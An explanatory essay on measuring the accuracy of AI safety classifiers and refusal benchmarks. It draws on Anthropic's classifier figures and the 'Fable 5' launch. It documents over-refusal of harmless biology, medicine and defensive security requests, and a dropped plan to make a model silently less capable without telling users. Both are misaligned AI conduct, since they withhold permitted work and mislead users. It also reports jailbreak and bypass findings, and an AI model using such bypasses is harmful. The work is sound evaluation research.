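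Ratios suffer more than differences, because the false flags add a similar amount to every system's rate. MLCommons grades each system by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Suppose the reference system's true rate is 10%. A system with three times that rate would get an apparent ratio of 1.2, and a nearly harmless one would get 0.9. Both would be graded "Good". Maple and colleagues say that relative grading is meant to absorb part of the error that all systems share. With these error rates it would instead hide most of the difference between systems. (The evaluator's lower false-flag rate on the benchmark's actual responses makes the problem smaller there.)

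The ranking of systems can also be wrong, because scorers often make different errors on different systems. If the evaluator's specificity were 62.1% on X's responses and 65% on Y's, Y would appear safer than X even though it let through twice as many target requests. This gap could easily arise if Y refused in one sentence and X gave long, careful answers that mentioned the danger. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's errors may vary with the length and format of a response.

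*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy can vary. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions, and two larger language models judged whether the answers were correct.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
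| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction. These judges were marking exam answers rather than looking for harm, but nothing suggests that a harm judge's errors would be more uniform across models.

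Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the J values and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe, since a small sample gives a wide interval. The check also requires human labels for every model, which offsets some of the labeling saved by sharing a correction.

A shared scorer is least trustworthy when it was also used to develop one of the systems it scores. In their work on celebrity erasure, Xiang and colleagues used a face detector to check that their edited training images no longer showed Taylor Swift, then used the same detector to test whether the finished model still generated her. The model could have learned to generate faces that this detector misses but a person would recognize. Rival methods developed without the detector would not have this advantage. MLCommons guards against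 this problem by keeping its evaluator's component models and prompts private and by excluding those models from the systems it tests.

### When people disagree

Both corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disputes. Whether that is realistic depends on the question people are asked.

Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave real help. A high rating on either question is enough for a violation, so reviewers can agree that a response breaks the policy while disagreeing about why. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819 responses. Any habit of that reviewer,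 such as treating fiction leniently, would look like an error by the evaluator.

Even a small rate of human error can make a good scorer look bad when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a reviewer recognizes all of them but also labels 2% of the harmless ones, or 19 responses, as harmful. A flawless scorer would label those 19 as harmless and so appear to miss 28% of the harmful responses. A second person could find these mistakes with little extra work by rechecking every response on which the scorer and the reviewer disagree, but wouldn't find mistakes that both had made.

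Some disagreement isn't error, because two careful people can differ over whether a bare male chest is nudity, or whether general advice about a drug helps someone misuse it. A more specific policy can settle many of these cases. Xiang and colleagues, for example, list the body parts that count as nudity and treat strong blur, cropping or clothing as successful removal.

When people still disagree about some cases, an evaluator can report a range. Suppose several people label 1,000 responses. They all call 30 harmful and 930 harmless, but they disagree about the other 40. The harmful rate is then between 3% and 7%, depending on how many of those 40 are counted as harmful.

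Medical statisticians sometimes estimate error rates without a reference standard. Suppose two scorers label two sets of responses, one with many harmful responses and one with few. In each set, the evaluator counts how often both scorers flag a response, how often each scorer alone flags one, and how often neither does. This gives three independent proportions per set, or six in total. The six unknowns are each scorer's sensitivity and specificity and each set's rate of harmful responses. The evaluator can solve for them if each scorer's error rates are the same in both sets and the scorers make their errors independently.

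Language-model judges probably fail the second condition, independence. Many are trained on similar text, so they may misjudge the same responses. If both judges flag a harmless answer because it mentions a pathogen, the method treats their agreement as evidence that the answer is harmful. Pairing a language model with a different kind of scorer, such as a keyword filter or a person, makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

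Often the evaluator only needs to know whether the uncertainty could change a decision. If one system's harmful rate is between 3% and 7% and another's is between 8% and 10%, the first is safer however people settle the disputed cases. If the ranges overlap, labelling more responses under the same policy may not show which system is safer, and someone has to decide what the policy means.

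## What deployed classifiers show

A benchmark measures how a removal system handles selected prompts, but not how often it interrupts people in ordinary use. Anthropic has published figures on this for the classifiers used with its Claude models. Most are *block rates*, the share of all traffic that the classifiers stop.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. The second updated its score as Claude wrote and stopped the answer once the score crossed a threshold. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around safeguards, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically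 significant.

Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack an early prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the system behind the 0.38-point rise. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Because the two results come from different operating points, quoting them together makes the system look better than either test showed. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, one participant found a single method that worked on all eight questions.

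Anthropic tested the 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. This was a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers score real exchanges without blocking any. They flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes in a summary as an 87% drop from the original system.

The 0.38-point figure is based on 19 conversations and is measured per conversation, while the newer figure is measured per query. A closer comparison gives a much smaller drop. For the 2026 paper, Anthropic also built a system of the 2025 type with newer training data, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from there to 0.05% is about a third, but its size depends partly on where Anthropic set the thresholds, since it had tuned the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

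The evidence that the new version also misses less is thin. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the rebuilt system's rate, testers would find between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Both rates are weaknesses found per attempt, so neither measures sensitivity.

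### Two stages in series

The 2026 version screens all traffic with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes that activity anyway. Suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, and the system blocks only after this second check. Doctors call this serial testing, where everyone gets a cheap test and those who test positive get a better one.

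Let $S_1$ and $F_1$ be the first stage's sensitivity and false positive rate, and let $S_2$ and $F_2$ be the second stage's rates among the requests that reach it. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, then

$$S = S_1 \times S_2, \qquad F = F_1 \times F_2$$

Suppose the first stage escalates 99% of target requests and 5.5% of benign ones, and the second blocks 95% of the target requests it receives and 0.9% of the benign ones. The combined sensitivity is 94% and the combined false positive rate is 0.05%. Out of 100,000 benign requests, 5,500 reach the second stage and about 50 are blocked. The sensitivities are invented, but the other figures are close to Anthropic's, whose probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

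If the first stage blocked requests by itself, it would stop all 5,500. Because the second stage checks them before anything is blocked, 5,450 of those users notice nothing, so a loose first stage does little harm to users. Loosening it further mostly adds computation. The combined false positive rate cannot exceed the rate the second stage would have if it checked every request, and the second stage should clear most of the extra requests because the probe scored them as less suspicious.

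A first stage that escalates too little does more harm than one that escalates too much, because the requests it lets through never reach the second stage. If the first stage escalates only 80% of target requests, a fifth of them get through even when the second stage is perfect. In an earlier two-stage version, Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in its own testing. About 10% of traffic then went to the second classifier, which cost three times as much to run as the first. Together, the two stages cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything.

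$F_2$ must be measured on escalated requests. Suppose the second classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of all benign traffic. Multiplying that by 5.5% gives a combined rate of about 0.03%, which is correct only if the two stages err independently. If the same words trigger both stages, the probe may escalate every request that the second classifier would wrongly block, and the combined rate would then stay at 0.5%.

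The 2026 system departs from the simple formula by averaging the two scores for escalated exchanges, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier. A high score from the probe can therefore lead to a block even when the classifier's score is fairly low. Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier agreed less on attacks than two ordinary classifiers did. If the system blocked a request only when both stages flagged it, it would miss every target request on which they disagreed. Averaging lets a high score from one stage make up for a low score from the other.

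OpenAI also filters biology in two tiers. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's first tier checks only whether the content is about biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. Most questions about biology are harmless, so a topic filter almost inevitably flags many harmless ones.

### Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, used classifiers of this kind with a far broader scope. Anthropic routed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Requests about cybersecurity and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers could also trigger the switch. On average, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A year earlier, however, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that it aimed to "narrowly target the most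 pernicious" misuses.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. In August, Anthropic added that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

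An overall rate below 5% can still mean that the safeguards block nearly everything one group of users asks. If 4% of sessions concern biology and all of them trigger the safeguards, along with 0.5% of other sessions, the overall rate is 4.5%. Outside tests found roughly this pattern. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test published online, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

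| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but 15 blocks out of 15 imply a true block rate of at least about 78% for questions like these. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that two testing companies had similar trouble. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a broader set, mostly science questions.

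Biologists objected that the classifiers interfered with ordinary work. Silicon Canals reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, triggered the biology classifier with almost the first message of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The article misquotes Anthropic's 5% figure, so it isn't the most careful source, but the complaint fits the test results. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, called the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic didn't dispute the effect on specialists, and even after loosening the safeguards in August, it wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

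In cybersecurity, the objection is that defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has found. Anthropic itself endorses the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A classifier that blocks the search for flaws therefore makes it harder to secure systems, as well as inconveniencing users.

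### The safety margin

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Building ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
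| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the bottom two rows that the classifiers stop anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. In ROC terms, Anthropic chose a low cut-off. The margin is also a buffer, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually get an answer to a low-risk request rather than a dangerous one.

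A dispute in June showed how the margin makes misses harder to count. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier, which stops that method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

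Anthropic maintains that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. If so, the requests were benign ones from the safety margin, and answering them was not a miss. One answer is harder to dismiss because it included code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic replies that every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An evaluator would count several misses if every request the classifiers are set to block is a target, but might count none if a miss has to give an attacker something new.

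### The August and September updates

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define allowed and forbidden biology, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The update mainly helped with health questions, teaching and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

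Anthropic's August announcement applies the 85% to all biology-related switches, which means a fall in the number of blocks, right or wrong. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, says the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which means a fall in the false positive rate for one group of benign requests. The two claims would agree only if nearly all the blocks had been on such requests.

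The cybersecurity rules also changed with Fable 5.1. Users may now search for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks the search more often serves attackers. Anthropic expects Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of that reduction comes from allowing requests that the old rules blocked, which doesn't require the classifier to get any better at telling requests apart.

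The Fable 5.1 system card reports a more informative test. Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from people using Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the language model labeled the sessions correctly, they are all benign, and the share blocked is the false positive rate for defensive coding.

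The Fable 5.1 classifiers caught essentially all of a separate set of harmful examples. Together, the two results suggest that the detector itself is better, not just that its cut-off is higher. But a system can score 100% on a test and still have lost a little sensitivity. If prohibited requests are rare and very harmful, that small loss could outweigh the gain for defensive coders.

### What a block rate leaves open

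A block rate $B$ adds correct blocks to mistaken ones:

$$B = \pi S + (1-\pi)F$$

Many combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate produce the same $B$. The next table uses a $B$ of 0.05%, the value from the Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and an assumed sensitivity of 95%.

| Prevalence of target requests | False positive rate | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.049% | 2% |
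| 0.01% | 0.041% | 19% |
| 0.05% | 0.0025% | 95% |

Nearly all of the blocks could be mistakes, or hardly any, depending on the prevalence, which Anthropic hasn't published. The block rate does limit the false positive rate, which can't be much above 0.05% in any of these cases. Anthropic's summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is fair as an upper limit. The block rate sets no lower limit on sensitivity, since a classifier that caught no harmful queries could have the same rate.

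A fall in blocks is just as ambiguous. Suppose 10,000 biology requests a day triggered Fable 5's safeguards before the August update, including 100 target requests, and 1,500 a day trigger them afterward. If all 8,500 newly allowed requests are benign, sensitivity hasn't changed. If 50 of them are target requests, the update has halved the number of target requests stopped, and blocks have still fallen by 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

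Users also change what they send in response to a strict classifier. A biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in June sends it no biology requests in July, so the block rate can fall without any change to the classifier. Comparing two classifiers on the same fixed sample of traffic avoids this problem.

OpenAI forecast that 0.07% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policy on sexual content. Conversely, this figure estimates the misses but not the blocks. Neither company's figure is enough to fill in the four cells of the table for its own system.

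### Verification bias

To learn how many target requests get through, reviewers have to read traffic that the classifiers allowed. If they read only flagged traffic, every target request they find is one that the classifiers caught, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. The same problem, known in medicine as *verification bias*, arises when only patients who test positive get a biopsy.

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are target requests. It blocks 800 of these and 500 benign ones. Reviewers who read all 1,300 blocked requests can calculate that 62% of the blocks were correct, but they learn nothing about the 200 target requests that the system let through.

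Now suppose they also read a random 20,000 of the 998,700 requests that the system allowed. They should find about four target requests. Scaling up gives

$$\frac{4}{20{,}000}\times 998{,}700 \approx 200$$

misses, and an estimated sensitivity of 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The estimate is correct on average but very uncertain. Finding four is compatible with anywhere from about 50 to 500 misses, which means a sensitivity between 61% and 94%.

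A two-stage system makes stratified sampling easier because the first stage has already sorted the traffic. The next table splits the reviewers' 20,000 readings between requests the second stage cleared and requests that never reached it.

| Group | Requests | Target requests | Reviewers read | Target requests they should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,300 | 800 | All | 800 |
| Escalated, then allowed | 53,700 | 150 | 10,000 | 28 |
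| Never escalated | 945,000 | 50 | 10,000 | None, or perhaps one |

The 28 target requests in the middle row give a reasonably firm estimate of the second stage's misses, between 100 and 220. The bottom row is less certain, because finding nothing in 10,000 requests is still compatible with about 280 misses among the 945,000. With 28 found in the middle row and none in the bottom row, the reviewers can say only that the system's sensitivity is probably between 62% and 89%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the first stage. This is another reason to set the first stage loosely, since doing so moves misses into the group where reviewers can find them.

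One of Anthropic's published tests has a weakness of this kind. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested how the classifiers handle requests to find software flaws, using traffic selected by its monitoring probes. If the probes miss some kind of harmful request, the sample won't contain it, so the test can't show how the classifiers handle it, even if they do well on the rest.

Anthropic also looks for misses outside its traffic. According to one of its safeguards reports, it rewards people who report ways around the classifiers and pays firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods. These searches can show that a gap exists, as the Amazon report did, but not what share of target requests pass through it.

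Random review requires stored traffic, but privacy concerns limit what can be stored. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. Business customers disliked this, and eligible ones can now use Fable 5.1 with no retention until a new system lets them store the data and do any human review themselves. Anthropic could then sample only other customers' traffic, unless the eligible customers agreed to review random samples of their own.

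### Falling back to a weaker model

Answering with an Opus model instead of refusing, known as *fallback*, makes each false positive less harmful but doesn't reduce their number. If the Opus answer is 80% as useful to the user as Fable's would have been, a false positive does a fifth as much harm as a refusal would, so the developer can accept five times as many for the same total harm.

How much a user loses when a request falls back to Opus depends on the question. Opus can explain mitochondria well, so a pupil who triggers the classifier loses almost nothing. Someone designing a protein loses much more, because the newer model, Fable, is furthest ahead on the requests for which people most want it.

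Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), defends releasing Fable with broad classifiers on the grounds that "the alternative to Fable was never Mythos," the version with fewer safeguards. Without the classifiers, users would have had Opus for every request instead of for about 5% of sessions. This argument works well against the view that Anthropic should have waited, but less well against a doctor who wanted a narrower classifier, since Anthropic built one within two months.

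Fallback also depends on the software around the model. In the anonymous exam test, Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. According to the test's write-up, one such error can halt a job shared among several agents. In Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, tasks scored zero if the safeguards intervened.

For target requests, fallback limits the harmful help to what the weaker model would give. Because the classifiers fired consistently throughout the capability tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cybersecurity than Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only as far as the classifiers are just as sensitive when people try to evade them, which Anthropic tests separately.

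Users also need to know that a fallback has happened. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 quietly less effective at helping develop frontier AI models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported criticism from AI researchers and developers. Understanding AI quotes one critic, Lambert, who called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and switched to visible fallback. Hidden blocks would also have made false positives harder to measure, because users can't report a mistaken block they don't know about.

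### Verified access

The other remedy is to find out who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards suited to professional research. A similar program for cybersecurity offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models to it.

Target requests should be rarer among verified scientists than among the public, so a larger share of the scientists' blocked requests would be benign. Suppose a classifier is 100 times as likely to flag a target request as a benign one. If 0.1% of the public's biology requests are target requests, about 9% of the flagged requests are too. If only 0.001% of verified scientists' requests are target requests, that share falls to about 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

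Verification is itself a screening test, applied to people instead of requests, and it makes both kinds of error. An impostor who passes can send many target requests past the looser safeguards, so one mistake produces a cluster of misses. In an earlier exemption scheme, Anthropic vetted each user by hand, checking the organization's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security. Security matters because anyone who steals a verified account gets its looser safeguards. Honest researchers can also fail to qualify. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organizations had access, so a biologist elsewhere still faced the public classifier even if their work was harmless.

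Moving scientists into a separate program also changes the figures for the public service. Suppose the public service receives 10,000 research-biology requests, ten of them target requests, and 8,000 of the benign ones move to the verified program. Prevalence in the public service rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or ten in 2,000. Its classifier would then make fewer mistaken blocks, and a larger share of its blocks would be correct, even if Anthropic had not changed it.

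## What current benchmarks leave out

Since 2003, medical researchers have had an agreed list of what a study of a diagnostic test should report. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current version and has 30 items. It helps readers check, for example, whether the comparison group contained only clearly healthy people.

Much of the list applies to concept removal. For example, the severity of disease among the sick corresponds to how dangerous the target requests were, and the other conditions among people without the disease correspond to the kinds of benign neighbor in the test.

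*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy) checklist to medical tests that use AI. Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items. The STARD-AI checklist covers the software version, any assessment of fairness, and whether the condition is as common in the data as in the people the test is meant for.

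STARD concerns what a paper reports, and QUADAS helps reviewers judge whether to believe the results. According to the University of Bristol, the third version of QUADAS came out in February 2026 and covers bias in the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. Reviewers first describe the ideal study for their question. They then judge each estimate separately, a change from the previous version, so they can accept a paper's sensitivity estimate and still doubt its false positive rate.

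Medical studies often fall short of these standards too. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 66% of the STARD items. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a cancer test, 20 of 28 estimates had a high risk of bias because of how researchers selected participants.

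### Eight checks on four tests

The table shows how four tests do on eight checks based on these tools. Two of the tests were discussed earlier, RefusalBench by Weidener and colleagues and the comparison of 13 erasure methods by Chen and colleagues. The third, *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to rewrite harmful health prompts into 31,920 harmless ones and tested 30 models. The fourth, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small language models.

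| Check | Weidener and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Prevalence expected in use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Benign requests | Neighbors only | Ordinary only | Neighbors only | None |
| Definitions and cut-offs fixed in advance | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
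| Scorer checked against people | On about 26 responses | On the unedited model's images | No | Only against another model |
| Confidence intervals | Yes, but some too narrow | No | No | Yes |
| Results by subgroup | By task | By theme | By health topic | By type of harm |
| Date and version of system | Month and version | Version | Version | Version |

None of the four gives an expected prevalence, so readers can't calculate what share of blocks would be correct in use. None includes both neighbors and ordinary requests, so none shows both the damage to specialists and the effect on everyday use. Larsen's test has no benign requests, whereas FORTRESS, a benchmark Marshall and colleagues cite, pairs its adversarial prompts with benign counterparts.

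Fixing the definitions in advance matters because a researcher who has seen the results can choose the definition that makes them look better. Weidener and colleagues froze their prompts and grading rules before testing any model. But their methods section defines the main refusal rate as direct refusals plus empty responses, while their results section counts direct and indirect refusals. The overall rate is about 30% under either definition.

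The problem is serious in Health-ORSC-Bench. Its hardest 1,000 prompts are ones that at least ten of 30 models refused, and Zhang and colleagues then report how often the same 30 models refuse them. The average refusal rate therefore had to be at least 33%, and it was 42%. The choice of models also affects the ranking. Seven of the 30 came from OpenAI, so a prompt that all seven refused needed only three more refusals to qualify, while a prompt that only Anthropic's three models refused needed seven more.

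Some prompts in the benchmark may not be benign. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt if at least four of seven safety classifiers rated it harmless, so up to three could have labeled it harmful. Fifteen models refused a request to recolor skin images so that they "buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to fake medical evidence. The benchmark counts all 15 refusals as errors. Its human reviewers categorized a sample of the original harmful prompts, which doesn't establish that the rewritten prompts are safe.

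The four tests work better for comparing systems. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, an extension for studies that compare tests, whose criteria include whether each case went through every test. Similarly, all four tests give every system the same prompts, so easier prompts can't explain a difference between two systems.

### Answers that are neither refusal nor help

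Medical researchers have to report how they handled unclear test results, because leaving them out can make a test look more accurate. Language model benchmarks also have a large group of unclear results. *OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond without refusing or giving the harmful answer.

Health-ORSC-Bench tries to measure this middle group with a *safe completion rate*. Zhang and colleagues describe a safe completion as a response that acknowledges the risks and gives substantial, accurate information. Their looser formula divides the number of partial and full answers, as classified by xAI's Grok-4, by the total number of responses. A full answer therefore counts as a safe completion even if it contains no warning or is dangerous.

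The measure still shows differences in usefulness that refusal rates miss. On the hardest prompts, the medical model Meditron-7B refused only 7% of the time, but its safe completion rate was below 10%, so more than 80% of its responses were neither refusals nor useful answers. Qwen-Max refused almost nothing and had a safe completion rate of about 70%, so about 30% of its responses were neither. Judged on refusals alone, both models would look very permissive, even though Qwen-Max is far more useful.

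The two measures also overlap. A program that searched for stock phrases counted 67% of GPT-5's responses as refusals, yet Zhang and colleagues place GPT models among those with high safe completion rates. Many responses probably contained a phrase such as "I can't help with that" and then gave some useful information. Grok-4 also classed some of these supposedly benign prompts as malicious, and a high rate of full answers to those prompts could be a bad sign.

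A better approach is to count four grades of response separately for benign and target requests. The next table shows counts per 100 requests for two invented systems, P and Q, with the same refusal rates.

| Response | P, benign | Q, benign | P, target | Q, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Reply with no real help | 5 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Safe partial answer | 10 | 25 | 14 | 4 |
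| Full answer | 80 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

P and Q both have a Youden's J of 0.75, calculated from refusals, and each fully answers one target request. But P fully answers 80 of the benign requests and Q only 10, so almost anyone would prefer P. An evaluator sees this difference only by grading helpfulness on benign requests as carefully as harm on target requests.

### One dangerous protocol and one rude joke

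Sensitivity counts a missed request for a rude joke the same as a missed request for a pathogen protocol. The false positive rate likewise counts all false positives equally. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical advice, objects that ordinary over-refusal scores treat refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to triage a patient. It weights each omission by how urgently the patient needs help. It also cites a study by Wu and colleagues of 31 language models on 100 real consultations, in which 76.6% of the clinical errors were omissions. Not all of these omissions were refusals, but they show that a medical model can fail mainly by leaving things out.

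Suppose a test has 100 target requests: 90 for rude jokes, nine for help with fraud and one for a pathogen protocol. An evaluator weights each request by severity, giving 1 to a joke, 10 to a fraud request and 1,000 to the protocol. A system that misses only ten jokes has a sensitivity of 90% and stops 99% of the weighted harm. A system that misses only the protocol has a sensitivity of 99% but stops 15% of the weighted harm.

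Weighting has a drawback, because the weighted score now depends almost entirely on one prompt. If the model happened to refuse that prompt on the day of the test, the score would be excellent. Evaluators also disagree about the weights. It therefore seems better to report sensitivity for each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights. Expected cost per request then becomes

$$EC = \sum_k \pi_k\,(1-S_k)\,M_k + \sum_j \beta_j\,F_j\,B_j$$

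Here $\pi_k$ is the share of all requests that are target requests of severity $k$, $S_k$ is the system's sensitivity to them, and $M_k$ is the harm from missing one. $\beta_j$ is the share of all requests that are benign requests of kind $j$, $F_j$ is how often the system blocks them, and $B_j$ is the harm from each block. A developer who cares mostly about catastrophes can see whether the test contained enough of the worst requests to estimate $S_k$ for them.

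The severity of a request is only a rough guide to how serious a miss is, because a model may answer a request for a pathogen protocol with material from a school textbook. The grader should therefore also record how much the response would help someone cause harm.

### Repeated tries and long conversations

Most benchmarks report how often a system stops a single request, but a determined person can ask again. If a system stops 99% of target requests and every try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries gets through is

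$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$$

Protection against ten tries is then about 90%, and against 100 tries only 37%.

Repeated tries at the same request are seldom independent, however. If the system always answers the same 1% of requests and never answers the rest, trying again makes no difference. More realistically, each request has its own chance $q$ of getting through on each try, and the share that gets through within $k$ tries is the average of $1-(1-q)^k$ over all requests. The next table compares three cases in which 1% of first tries get through.

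| Tries | Every request gets through 1% of the time | A tenth of requests get through 10% of the time, the rest never | One request in 100 always gets through, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

A benchmark has to try each prompt more than once to distinguish these cases. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safeguards. For each request, they first generated one response by always picking the most likely next word, then 10,000 responses with random variation.

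| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | After 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Requests differ greatly in how likely they are to get through Llama 3.1 8B. After 10,000 tries, 26% had never done so, whereas practically all would have got through long before then if each had a 1.6% chance on every try. The true values therefore lie between the outer columns of the earlier table. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also let through the same share of requests on one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000.

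With so many tries, even a very accurate judge can inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often, because false flags on one response in 50,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's entire 17.9%. Unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's responses, most of Llama's 74% probably reflects harmful responses.

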